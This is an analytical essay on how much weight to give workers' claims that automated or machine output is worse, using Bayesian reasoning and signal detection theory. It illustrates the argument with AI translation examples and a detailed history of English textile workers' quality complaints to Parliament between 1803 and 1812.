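# When workers say automated output is worse: how to weigh their judgment of quality

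## What a worker's complaint about quality is evidence of

Practitioners, the people who do a job for a living, often judge that a machine does it worse. English textile workers made this complaint in the early nineteenth century. Translators now make it about machine translation, programmers about AI-written code, and some radiologists about software that reads scans. An employer, a customer, a legislature or a company testing an AI model then has to decide how much of it to believe. The decision is awkward because practitioners usually know better than anyone else what a flaw looks like, but many of them also gain or lose pay, employment, standing or future commissions depending on the answer.

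Local 34-UNITE HERE, the union for 3,933 clerical and technical workers at Yale University, reports in *Artificial University* that errors by AI systems have sometimes lowered the quality of service on campus. It also reports that AI is slowly removing its members' jobs, because an employer with AI can leave posts empty when people quit or retire. The members who write the memos and answer the queries are well placed to notice the errors, but their posts are also the ones that would go. Dismissing their complaint for that reason would mean ignoring whatever they know about the errors. It is better to work out how much weight the complaint deserves given their stake, and simple arithmetic helps a lot once it is clear what the workers are claiming.

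### What "worse" can mean

A translator who says that a machine's output is worse than a colleague's may mean that it has more errors per thousand words. Or the translator may mean that the machine gets a dosage wrong in one sentence in a million, even though it makes fewer errors overall. Suppose a human makes twenty slips per ten thousand words and one dangerous error per million, while a machine makes ten slips and three dangerous errors over the same lengths. The machine is then better on average but makes three times as many dangerous errors.

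Lists of disasters are evidence about rare cases and don't show whether automated output is worse on average. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), an interpreter's blog post, describes a man whom police arrested because a machine had turned an innocent greeting into a threat, and an international broadcaster that had to drop an AI translation service after a politically explosive mistake. The interpreter has a stake in the question, but the cases are specific and anyone can look them up. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish outlet Realtid, reports that Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month. At that volume, one grave error in every hundred million words would produce ten thousand grave errors a month, and human translators might do no better per word. *The government's AI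 translation tool keeps making mistakes* (MobileSyrup, 2026), a news story, reports many errors in the first six months of GCTranslate, the Canadian federal government's tool. To show that the tool is worse, someone would have to compare those errors with the number of words translated and with a comparable amount of human work.

Counting errors also requires a standard for what an error is. David Garvin's *What Does “Product Quality” Really Mean?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, sorts definitions of product quality into five approaches. The short glossary *Definitions of Quality* summarizes them as excellence (the "transcendent" approach), the quantity of some attribute of the product, fitness for the intended use, conformance to specifications, and quality relative to price.

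Practitioners often judge output by their trade's own standard, which tends to mix excellence with conformance to specification. A programmer may object to code that runs correctly but repeats itself and ignores the project's conventions. The person using the program may never care, or may care three years later, when somebody has to change it. Both sides can also be right when the automated work is cheaper. A buyer who pays a tenth of the old fee for a translation with twice as many mistakes may have made a good bargain, even though the translator is right that it is worse.

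Each of these claims needs different evidence. A random sample of a few hundred pieces can show which output is better on average by an agreed standard, but it will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million pieces. No sample can show whether the trade's standard is the right one to use.

### Flaws that buyers cannot see

Customer satisfaction, a common reply to practitioners who complain about quality, may prove little because customers cannot always judge the quality of what they bought. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods whose quality a buyer can inspect before purchase from goods whose quality shows in use, and in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods. *The economics of credence goods* explains that consumers of these goods can tell how much use they got from them but not whether they received the quality they needed, and sometimes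 not even which quality they received. *On doctors, mechanics, and computer specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006) gives repairs as the typical example, since a driver knows that the car runs again but not whether the old part was broken. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe this inability to verify quality, even after consumption, as frequent in markets for expert services.

A hidden flaw is a defect that people cannot see when they buy or use a product. Some hidden flaws appear later, as knitters said happened with the cheap stockings at the centre of a dispute in 1812. Others may never be noticed. Someone who reads a contract in translation, without knowing the original language, will not discover that the translation left a "not" out of a clause unless that clause comes to matter.

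AI-written text poses a further difficulty because the features that please a reader can also hide flaws. Colliander relays a warning from experts that the more natural a machine translation sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds were more satisfied with answers that went deeper and cited more references, even when those answers were of doubtful credibility. These results come from one group, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

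A practitioner's complaint tells the buyer most when it concerns flaws the buyer cannot see. False complaints about such flaws are also the hardest to expose, because the buyer cannot check whether the flaw exists. Research on credence goods focuses mainly on this second problem, since an expert seller who can diagnose what a customer needs can also cheat the customer.

### How far a complaint should move a listener

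Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for changing a belief in the light of evidence, has a convenient form in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the output is worse, divided by its probability if the output is not worse. In the example below, a listener starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a machine's output is worse. The probabilities are invented.

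| Evidence | Probability if the output is worse | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is worse, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers complain | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Workers do not complain | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Workers list defects and a third party confirms them | 70% | 10% | 7 | 87.5% |

A complaint multiplies the odds that the output is worse by 90/60, which makes them 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The complaint is weak evidence because these workers would probably have complained even if the output were no worse. They need not be lying, since a sincere worker who dislikes the machine and expects to find fault with it would produce the same 60% complaint rate in the second column.

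Silence changes the listener's estimate more than a complaint does. If workers with a reason to complain say nothing, the odds that the output is worse fall to a quarter of what they were, but only if the workers were free to speak. Local 34 reports that many of its members feel steady pressure from managers to use AI, and such pressure could keep people quiet about bad output. Suppose fear cuts the chance of a complaint to 30% when the output is worse and 20% when it is not. A complaint still has a ratio of 1.5, but silence now has a ratio of 70/80, which lowers the listener's estimate that the output is worse from 50% to only 47%. An employer who has made workers afraid to complain can therefore learn almost nothing from their silence.

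The confirmed list is the strongest evidence. Its ratio of 7 already covers the complaint, since anyone who hands over a list of defects has complained, so it should not be multiplied by the complaint's 1.5. The list is still not proof, because a listener who had good reason to put the chance of worse output at only 10% beforehand would end at about 44%.

The 10% in the table's last row also depends on how long the worker searched. Any large body of work contains defects, including work done by people, and someone who looks for long enough will find a few that a third party would confirm. As the search grows, the chance of producing a list of defects from adequate output rises towards the chance of producing one from bad output, and the ratio between them falls towards 1. A list is therefore weaker evidence the harder its compiler had to look. Ten defects from the first twenty pages of a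 manual are much stronger evidence than ten from several years of the world's news. The listener can also ask the same person to do the same search on work that people did by hand.

### When many workers complain

If each worker's complaint depends only on the quality of the output, the likelihood ratios of separate complaints can be multiplied. Ten complaints with a ratio of 1.5 each would then have a combined ratio of about 58, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 98%. This calculation is wrong when something else makes the workers complain together.

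The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a short proof. For two workers, A and B, the likelihood ratio of hearing both complain is the ratio for A's complaint multiplied by a second ratio:

P(B complains, given that A has and the output is worse) ÷ P(B complains, given that A has and the output is not worse)

If B is just as likely to join A when A is wrong as when A is right, this second ratio equals 1 and B's complaint adds no evidence to A's. Goldman calls B a "non-discriminating reflector" of A. The same is true of a colleague who joins in only four times out of ten, if that rate is the same whether or not the complaint is true.

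Goldman's examples are a guru's disciples and people who pass on a rumour, but a shared motive can also make complaints dependent on one another, even among workers who have never met. Suppose that when a new machine's output is good, the whole trade feels threatened and every worker complains in 60% of cases, while nobody complains in the other 40%. When the output is worse, everybody complains in 90% of cases. Ten thousand complaints are then no stronger evidence than one, and a listener who started at even odds should move to 60% and no further. Real trades will fall somewhere between this and full independence. If a second worker joins the first 95% of the time when the output is worse and 85% of the time when it is not, the two complaints together move even odds to about 63%.

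Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but rejects Goldman's general principle that dependent opinions add nothing and defends a qualified form of relying on numbers. This view has some merit when workers choose whom to follow. If an experienced translator endorses a colleague's complaint without checking it, because that colleague has usually been right, the endorsement is some evidence that the colleague is reliable, which gives the original complaint more weight. An endorsement adds little when workers follow one another out of a shared fear.

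A second worker's agreement adds more evidence if that worker reached the opinion in a way that could have ended in disagreement. Goldman describes two such ways. The second person may have reached the view separately, like an eyewitness standing on another corner, or may have heard the first person's reasons and tried to refute them. A translator who checks a colleague's list of errors against the originals, and strikes out any that are not real errors, therefore adds a good deal, whereas signing a petition adds little. A union's report should count as little more than one worker's opinion unless it shows how many members encountered errors themselves and reported them separately. Agreement is more useful still when it comes from someone without the shared motive, such as a retired practitioner or one whose own job is safe.

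### Telling flaws apart and being quick to call them

A practitioner may complain a lot because they see flaws that others miss, or because they call work flawed on slight grounds. Signal detection theory, which began in the study of perception, distinguishes these explanations. Applied to quality, it assumes that each piece of work gives the rater (anyone who judges its quality, practitioner or not) an impression of how bad it is. Flawed work seems worse on average, but some sound work looks bad and some flawed work looks fine. The rater flags a piece when the impression of badness passes a threshold. A rater's discrimination is how well they tell flawed work from sound work, and their strictness is how readily they call work flawed.

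Two shares describe a rater's behaviour: H, the share of flawed work that the rater flags, and F, the share of sound work that the rater flags. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 1.28, while 40% and 10% become -0.25 and -1.28. d' measures discrimination and is 0 for someone who cannot tell flawed work from sound work. c measures where the rater's threshold lies relative to the neutral point midway between the two kinds of work. It is negative for a rater who is quick to flag work and positive for one who is slow to.

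The two raters in the next table are also invented.

| | H | F | d' | c | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.17 |
| Lenient rater | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | +0.5 | 6 | 0.44 |

The two raters tell good work from bad equally well, but the strict one catches more flaws and raises more false alarms. The last two columns show how much their verdicts change the chance that a piece is flawed, starting from 50%. An objection from the lenient rater raises it to 86%, while one from the strict rater raises it only to 69%. Approval from a habitual complainer is more informative than approval from someone who rarely objects, since a pass from the strict rater lowers the chance of a flaw to 14% and a pass from the lenient rater lowers it only to 31%.

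A worker who wants the machine to fail can call its output bad more readily than before and still see its quality just as clearly. The worker would then be biased, but that would not show that the worker cannot tell good output from bad.

Testing whether a worker can tell good output from bad requires showing them both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a memory test. Someone who studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes" to each, gets a perfect score but may remember nothing, since a person who says yes to every face would score the same. The test must include new faces to distinguish the two. Similarly, a collection of machine failures shows that the person who compiled it can recognise bad output, but not how often they would condemn good output.

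This confusion has arisen before in medicine and industry. Stanislaw and Todorov recall a 1949 address by the president of the Radiological Society of North America, who noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. People found this disturbing until they learned that the radiologists' thresholds differed, which partly explained the disagreement. Factory inspectors tend to catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold drifts while their ability to see faults stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov caution that d' is unaffected by strictness only if the impressions from sound and flawed work both follow normal curves with the same spread, and that equal spread is a doubtful assumption in some tasks. A modest difference in d' between two groups of raters may therefore be partly a difference in strictness. Where H and F are available, an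 evaluator can also use them to correct a raw count of flags.

A rater who seems strict may have a different idea of the job. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four AI models to invented mental health questions. They scored each answer on eight factors, using a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written it. Although the three had trained together on the scale for 90 minutes, their average marks ranged from 3.64 for the strictest to 4.19 for the most lenient. They differed most on whether an answer was clear about the limits of what an AI can do. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 to which the most lenient had given a 4. Interviews showed that the strictest gave high marks only if the answer reminded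 the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the most lenient was content if it did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

This psychiatrist gave the same mark to 92% of the answers, which makes it almost useless for finding the better ones, but it clearly shows that nearly every answer breaks a rule the psychiatrist holds. Jafari and colleagues had no independent measure of which answers were good, so H and F can't be calculated for these raters, and the marks alone can't show whether one rater is better than another at telling good answers from bad. It is better to ask a strict practitioner what rule they are applying before averaging the marks, because an average of the two psychiatrists' scores would reflect neither one's view.

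### What an outsider can check about the person complaining

Most people who hear a complaint cannot measure anyone's H and F, so they have to judge the person. Goldman's paper is about a novice in this position, facing two experts who contradict each other. It lists five things the novice can look at: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, what people qualified to assess experts think of them (credentials included), their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman focuses on experts with superior knowledge of a subject and largely sets aside those with superior skill, such as violinists and textile designers. Practitioners have some of both, but a complaint about quality relies on their knowledge, since someone can knit beautifully and still be a poor judge of knitting.

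Outsiders find arguments hard to judge because many of the steps are esoteric, Goldman's word for statements whose truth a novice cannot check. A novice can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not, which Goldman treats as a fallible sign of greater expertise. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, considers this a poor sign because a well-prepared debater will seem more knowledgeable than a real expert who is not a good debater. This objection has some force in disputes over automation, where the company selling the machine will often have the better-prepared speakers.

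Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap might come partly from companies choosing more promising drugs to study, but it is large enough to make the source of funding worth checking. Levy replies that lasting disputes have interests on both sides, and that weighing them against each other takes expertise. Automation clearly involves interests on both sides. The worker may lose a job if the machine works, and the manager who bought it may be embarrassed if it does not, so it would be a mistake to discount only the worker's judgment. It also makes sense to give the most weight to people who speak against their own interest, such as a manager who admits that the new tool makes more errors.

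Goldman puts most hope in track records, because outsiders can later check some statements that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, an outsider who cannot diagnose a broken air-conditioning system can see whether it runs after the repair. Levy responds with the example of brake pads. If the new ones work well, the mechanic is evidently competent at fitting them, but the customer still does not know whether the old ones needed replacing. Finding out would require assigning a large number of drivers to mechanics at random. This is the problem of hidden flaws again, and it limits how far a satisfied customer's testimony can support a reputation, equally for practitioners and machines.

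Levy concludes that people use tests like Goldman's only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so the tests don't help people who don't know whom to trust in the first place. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, likewise argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements among experts. But Levy's main examples are climate change and pandemic policy, where the evidence is vast and organised interests try to obscure it. A complaint that a machine's translations are bad is usually a much smaller matter. The listener can ask which sentences are wrong, show them to a bilingual person with no stake in the dispute, and get an answer the same day. Choosing that person takes some trust, as Levy would point out, but less than accepting either party's word.

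If a flaw will only show later, the listener can ask the practitioner to predict which pieces will fail, how, and by when, and then check those predictions against an outcome measure, which is a result in the world such as a program that crashes or a cancer that a scan reader missed. A practitioner who had only a motive to complain would find it hard to make a few correct predictions of this kind. Flaws that never surface can't be tested this way, so the listener has to rely on a third party's opinion, and Levy's objection applies in full to the choice of that third party.

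## How Parliament judged textile workers' complaints, 1803 to 1812

Between 1803 and 1812, English textile workers complained to Parliament that a finishing machine damaged woollen cloth, that hosiers were selling stockings worth less than they looked, and that manufacturers were passing off poor lace as the best. The workers stood to lose jobs or pay, and shoppers would have missed most of the flaws they described. Few members could tell good knitting from bad, so Parliament had to decide whom to believe or find a way to check the complaints.

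The workers also had a tactical reason to complain about quality. Old statutes and charters already regulated how people made cloth and stockings, and asking Parliament to stop a fraud was more acceptable than asking it to set wages. The committee that heard the knitters in 1812 stressed that no witness had asked for wage regulation. A worker whose real grievance was pay therefore had good reason to complain about quality instead, which makes the complaint weaker evidence that the goods were bad.

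### Gig mills and woollen cloth

A gig mill raised the nap of woollen cloth, the fuzzy surface that workers then cut level with heavy shears. Rollers drew the cloth across a turning drum set with teasels. Shearmen, called croppers in Yorkshire, had raised the nap by hand.

A statute from the reign of Edward VI (1547 to 1553) prohibited gig mills. According to William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, a machine of that name reached Wiltshire in about 1802 and set off riots, although manufacturers in Gloucestershire had been using similar machinery for some time. The workmen wanted Parliament to enforce the ban. It was unclear whether the ban applied, because the new machines may have differed from those that Edward's Parliament had in mind. Parliament took evidence in 1803 and 1806.

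Cunningham, writing about a century later, reports that the committee focused on the quality of the work. Once its members were convinced that the machine did not damage the fabric and worked at least as well as people did by hand, they did not want to support the ban. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) dates the repeal of the old laws to 1809.

Of all the textile complaints, this one came closest to being refuted, because the committee asked whether the machine did worse work and decided that it did not. Cunningham reports this conclusion without explaining how the members reached it. He does not mention anyone comparing two halves of the same cloth, one finished by hand and the other by machine. If the members relied on what manufacturers told them, the verdict reflects the manufacturers' interests just as the complaint reflected the shearmen's. Cunningham himself calls the machines'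 work "cheaper and better", but if he took this from the committee, it is not additional evidence.

On another matter, the same committee checked the workers' claims against records. Yorkshire's small clothiers, who made cloth in their own houses, feared that factories would drive them out of business. The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture*, published in 1806, cites figures that officers had collected at the mills where clothiers took their cloth for processing. Yorkshire's output of broad cloth had grown from 190,332 pieces in 1792 to 300,237 in 1805, while the factories made at most 8,000 pieces a year. The committee concluded that the fear was, for the present at least, "wholly without foundation". The officers counted pieces but had no reason to record how well they wore, so the committee had no such figures for the quality of gig-mill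 finishing.

Its members also thought well of machinery in general. They credited it with "improving the quality and cheapening the fabrication" of British exports, and valued woollen exports at nearly £9 million a year. Growing exports are some evidence that machines were not ruining the cloth, but little evidence about the gig mill, which performed only one of many processes and was used only in some districts.

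That variation between districts may have mattered. According to a footnote in Cunningham, the Leeds manufacturer William Hirst claimed in 1844 that Yorkshire cloth made before 1813 would not bear gig finishing, whereas West of England cloth did. Hirst also said he was the first to make a cloth on which the machines could be used with advantage. He was writing more than thirty years after the event, and the worse the older cloth had been, the more credit he deserved for the new. But he was an employer and gained nothing by supporting the croppers. The 1806 report gives his claim slight support, since it mentions that West of England cloth was acknowledged to be excellent and had been superior "till of late". The main evidence against him is that some Yorkshire owners were already running gig mills before 1813. Randall mentions a mill near Leeds, with gig mills inside, that caught fire early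 in 1812. Those owners presumably found that the finished cloth would sell.

If Hirst was right, a Gloucestershire manufacturer who said the gig mill did no harm and a Yorkshire cropper who said it spoiled cloth could both have been telling the truth. The committee's verdict would have been correct for one kind of cloth and wrong for the other. To find out, the committee would have needed to compare cloth from each district finished with the gig mill and by hand.

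### Stockings cut from wide fabric

The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire worked on stocking frames, hand-operated machines that knitted a whole row of loops at a time. Most rented their frames and earned a piece rate from a hosier, the merchant who gave out the work and sold the stockings.

A knitter on an ordinary frame shaped the stocking while knitting it, and the trade called the result "fashioned" or "full-wrought". A wide frame had more needles in each row and produced a broad, flat sheet. Workers cut leg shapes out of the sheet and sewed them into stockings called "cut-ups". This was quicker and took less skill. Knitting Together, a website on the history of framework knitting, dates wide frames to 1776. Randall adds that manufacturers had long used the frames without dispute to make pantaloons and other goods. Disputes began when hosiers started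 using them to make stockings early in the nineteenth century.

A cut-up is weakest at its cut edge. Knitted fabric consists of linked loops, and scissors leave some of them open, so the fabric can unravel and the seam can give way under strain. The edges of a fashioned stocking are closed in the knitting. The two might look much the same on a shop counter. The Nottingham Review explained in December 1811 that men were breaking frames because the goods made on them were "of little worth" and "deceptive to the eye", not because the frames were "upon any new construction".

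The choice of targets supports the newspaper's explanation. When attackers broke into the house of a Bulwell hosier in November 1811, they smashed his wide frames and left the standard ones. Earlier that year, knitters at Arnold had removed some wires from frames that were making cut-ups, which stopped production without lasting damage. The machine-breakers called themselves Luddites, and Randall argues that their image as blind enemies of technology seriously misstates their attitude to machinery. Cunningham found that the stocking frame had barely changed in the sixty years before 1812. At the time, however, the Duke of Newcastle wrote to the Home Secretary about "a new machine" that allowed manufacturers to employ women in place of men.

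These attacks show which products the knitters objected to but not why. A knitter who thought cut-ups were rubbish and one who only wanted to be rid of cheaper competition would both have broken wide frames. Hosiers paid less for cut-ups, which women and apprentices could make with little training. By late November attackers were also breaking frames because the work on them paid reduced rates, and some because women worked them. A threatening letter to the hosier George Rowbottom demanded work that was "full fashion full price and proper size", and its writer gave no sign of seeing quality and pay as separate matters.

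John Blackner, who had been a framework knitter for 32 years, told Parliament how he thought the decline had happened. *John Blackner & Edward Allen speak at the Select Committee* (2012), a retelling on the Luddite Bicentenary blog, summarises his evidence. In his account, shoddy practices lowered the quality of the goods and sales fell. Hosiers then tried to make more profit on the smaller quantity they sold and introduced cut-ups, which lowered quality further. The branch he described had shrunk from 500 frames in 1795 to "one or two" in 1812. These figures don't show that bad stockings caused the collapse, and James Hooley, a hosier who gave evidence two months later, blamed fashion for the weak demand for fine goods.

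### Lace that lost its shape

The complaint about lace was more precise. Thomas Large, a knitter for 17 years and a member of the committee lobbying for the knitters, testified on 13 May 1812. Luddite Bicentenary's *Parliamentary Select Committee on the Framework-knitters Petition commences* (2012) summarises his evidence that "single-press" lace was looped once instead of twice and lost its shape after washing. Some manufacturers had sold it as the best kind available and made huge profits.

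Large described a hidden flaw that anyone could have checked for. He said what the maker had left out, when the buyer would discover it, and what deception made the flaw profitable. He made only plain silk stockings and gloves, so he knew less about lace than a lace knitter would have, but he also had less to gain from a ban on one kind of lace.

Some employers had apparently agreed with the workers. Joseph Hume, a member of Parliament who opposed the bill the knitters wanted, said so in a speech recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*. According to Hume, the masters had resolved in 1808 and 1809 to stop making inferior and fraudulent wares because these injured the trade. He could not say whether they meant it, and added that they failed to keep the agreement because the profits were too great. An employer who admits that his own trade sells bad goods is more convincing than a worker who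 says so, although makers of better lace would also have gained if their rivals had stopped selling the cheap kind.

The men who threatened manufacturers objected to the same goods. In a letter dated 16 February, which Russell (1906) prints in *The Luddites*, some of them ordered three men to stop making "those bad articles Single Press & 2 Course Warp". Two-course warp was another cheap net. They warned that they had ways of setting fire to a house when they could not reach the frames.

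Large also claimed that bad goods had wrecked the trade, saying that 1,200 frames were at work in 1807 and only 150 by 1812. But Britain's Orders in Council began a trade blockade against Napoleon in 1807, and the United States responded in 1809 by closing its ports to British ships. Large recognised that the blockade had hurt sales and thought it had led hosiers to adopt the new practices. On that account, poor goods followed the loss of markets, so the fall in the number of frames cannot show how much harm the goods did by themselves. A listener could therefore doubt that bad lace had ruined the trade while believing what Large said about the washing.

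### Two reports in two months

A House of Commons select committee reported on the knitters' petitions on 27 May 1812 and again on 16 July. The first report accepted most of what the knitters had said about quality, but the second withdrew much of that support. Luddite Bicentenary summarises the first report in *Parliamentary Select Committee on the Framework-knitters Petitions is released* (2012) and reproduces the second in *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012).

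| | 27 May | 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Knitters, and only one hosier | Nottingham hosiers as well, at considerable length |
| Stockings | Ban cut-ups | Remove clauses on the hosiery business |
| Lace | Ban single-press lace | Regulate lace to ensure a "more serviceable and perfect quality" |
| Duration | No time limit mentioned | Expire early in 1815 unless Parliament renews the law |

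The committee admitted in July that its first report had rested "almost entirely on ex-parte evidence", meaning evidence from one side. This was partly because only one hosier had been willing to testify. The others may have stayed silent because they had no good answer, but some may have been afraid. In April two men had shot and wounded the hosier William Trentham, who was said to have cut the wages of two women and told them to complain to Ned Ludd, the machine-breakers' mythical leader. Threats by either workers or employers can make the other side's silence uninformative.

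The hosiers who did appear in July said little about whether their stockings lasted. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Parliamentary Select Committee for the Framework-knitters Bill is reconvened* (2012) summarises the evidence of two of them and openly favours the knitters. John Parker objected to restrictions on any business, although he conceded that they would probably not affect his own. None of his goods met the standards in the bill, and he seemed to know little about the machinery or what his workmen did with it. Hooley, who made cut-up gloves and could not keep up with demand, denied that shoddy goods existed, but said he saw no reason not to sell them if people would buy them.

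The committee had some reason to change its mind after this. It had heard the likely costs of the bill from people who would bear them, and it repeated, with fewer exceptions than in May, its view that trade should be left to "find its own level". The committee was judging legislation, and its July report contains no finding that cut-ups were as good as fashioned stockings. Hume told the Commons that the committee had struck out the hosiery clauses because the hosiers had proved every one of them absurd, but he opposed the bill, and a clause may be unworkable even if the goods it would ban are bad.

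The committee sensibly spent less time on the Leicester hosiers, who had told it that their evidence would be much the same as Nottingham's.

The rules on lace survived a hearing at which opponents could attack them, which makes the complaint about lace somewhat more credible than the one about stockings. Their survival would be stronger evidence if lace manufacturers had tried hard to refute Large and failed. But Hume complained that the House had too little evidence from master manufacturers to judge the bill's schedules of work and prices. The lace clauses may have lasted longer because fewer people opposed them.

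Neither report mentions a test of quality. The committee could have bought samples of single-press lace and the best kind, washed both, and compared them the next morning. Testing stockings would have taken longer, perhaps a few weeks of wear. The members heard from more people in July than in May, but they were still weighing one side's word against the other's.

### Demand as an answer to the charge of poor quality

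The Commons passed the reduced bill on 21 July, and the House of Lords rejected it three days later. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints the debate. The Earl of Lauderdale objected that Parliament would be banning an article because it was supposedly not good, even though it was in great demand at home and for export. He said that demand should regulate supply, and asked what the people of Nottingham would say if Parliament banned worsted and thread stockings on the supposition that everyone would then wear silk.

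The comparison works only if buyers know what they are getting. Anyone can see the difference between worsted and silk, so a person who buys worsted has chosen it. According to Large, a buyer of single-press lace might believe that it was the best on the market. Sales to such buyers show that the lace looked good in the shop, which the knitters had never denied.

When buyers cannot tell good from bad, sales can be strong even in a market that serves them poorly. In an invented example, lace that keeps its shape costs 8 shillings to make and is worth 10 to buyers, while lace that doesn't costs 4 and is worth 5. If buyers cannot tell the two apart and half the lace on sale is of each kind, they will pay at most the average value, 7 shillings and sixpence. This is less than good lace costs to make, so its makers give up. Bad lace then sells at between 4 and 5 shillings, perhaps in large quantities,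 although every buyer would rather have paid 8 shillings for good lace. Lauderdale would see great demand for bad lace both in this case and if buyers knowingly preferred it, so demand alone does little to show which is true (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

In the Commons, Hume had made a better case for the market. He argued that people who buy a thing to use once or twice waste money if they pay more for a durable one. In Turkey, he said, anyone who could afford a new outfit had to have one every year. French cloth was flimsy but lasted the year, looked as good as strong English cloth, and cost a third less. Hume had seen it selling in Cairo in June 1810 at a 30% profit, when English cloth would not sell for what it had cost to make and ship. He also argued that if Parliament banned cheap lace, buyers abroad who could not afford the more expensive kind would stop wearing lace.

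These buyers know that the goods are flimsy and are content with them. A practitioner who calls such goods worse is right by the trade's standard, but that is no reason to stop people from buying them. Hume's example does not prove that lace buyers were like this, because he did not show that they knew what they were buying. He could have tried to show it by comparing prices. If single-press lace sold for much less than the best, buyers had a warning. If it sold for nearly as much, as Large's story of huge profits implies, many buyers were probably deceived. Hume called the lace cheap and Large said that some manufacturers had sold it as the best, but both may have been right about different sellers.

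Hume had also heard that a single firm had sold £200,000 worth of two-course warp net in two or three years. This is some evidence of repeat business, since many customers would have had time to wash their lace and decide whether to buy more. But disappointed customers can avoid bad lace only if they can recognise it. If it looks like good lace and sells under the same name, they may stop buying lace altogether, and honest makers lose business too. According to Hume, the workmen generally believed that something like this had happened, and that lace had fallen into disrepute because nothing distinguished one kind from another.

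A speech by the poet Lord Byron in the Lords in February 1812 casts some doubt on Lauderdale's claim of great demand at home. Hansard records Byron saying that the work done on one kind of frame was "inferior in quality", could not be sold at home, and was made in haste for export. The trade called it "Spider work". Byron had no job to lose, but he had spent only a short time in Nottinghamshire and did not say how he knew, so he may have been passing on what the knitters told him. If he was right, customers so far away would have found it harder to complain or to trace a bad batch to its maker. They may also have wanted exactly what they got, as Hume said of the Turks.

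Hume conceded that it was wrong to dress up an inferior article and sell it to inexperienced buyers at the highest prices. He proposed that manufacturers should, "if practicable", put a distinguishing mark on each kind of lace, as the Tewkesbury Act already required. Parliament had passed that Act after English two-thread cotton yarn was sold as four-thread yarn from India. Marking was a better remedy than the ban, provided that someone could enforce it, because buyers could still get slight lace if they wanted it and could tell which lace was the best. Someone would have had to check that the marks were true, and the lace knitters were best able to do that.

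The Lords did not take up the idea, and they defeated the bill by putting it off for three months. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, said that commerce prospered the less Parliament meddled with it, and that Britain owed its superiority in manufactures to machinery. Lord Holland warned that such legislation had devastated other countries, and Lord Sidmouth, the home secretary, hoped nobody would ever bring up a bill on this principle again. None of the four speakers discussed whether the lace lost its shape, so the vote is no evidence that the lace was sound.

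### What became of the stockings

The Nottingham Review had described the new goods as "pregnant with the seeds of destruction" for the trade, but later events counted partly against this prediction. The trade survived, and so did cut-ups. Knitting Together's *The 1844 Royal Commission* reports that the number of stocking frames rose from 29,595 in 1812 to 48,482 in 1844. Knitters could earn 11 shillings a week in newer lines, including cut-ups, compared with about 7 shillings for basic stockings. But the knitters of ordinary stockings were desperately poor, and in 1843 more than 25,000 framework knitters petitioned Parliament again.

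Parliament responded with an inquiry by a commissioner, R. M. Muggeridge, who spent nearly two years on it and reported in 1845. According to Victoria County History's *The City of Leicester* (1958), workmen widely blamed their low wages on "spurious" hosiery. By this they meant cut-ups and "straight-down hose", which makers knitted without shaping and then shaped on a separate device. Both were cheaper to produce than fashioned stockings.

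Muggeridge attributed low wages chiefly to an excess of knitters over the work available, in passages that a member read to the Commons in 1847 (Hansard, *Hosiery Manufacture Bill*). The trade was easy to learn, so unemployed people from other occupations kept entering it. The knitters' own account only partly conflicts with his, because a trade is easier to enter when its product takes little skill to make.

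The evidence on quality from the 1840s is mixed. Muggeridge suggested that better-made and more tasteful hosiery would probably revive trade, and expected consumers to insist on it, so he probably thought much of what was on sale could be improved. But T. Chaplin, a witness from Hinckley in Leicestershire, said the goods were getting better almost every week while wages kept falling. If so, bad goods could hardly explain the fall in wages there. Cunningham later drew on the 1845 evidence and blamed "reckless competition" among manufacturers who cared only about cheapness. He thought the old rules on quality had been aimed at a real evil, though the old methods no longer worked. This is one historian's judgment, and he disagreed with the workers about gig mills.

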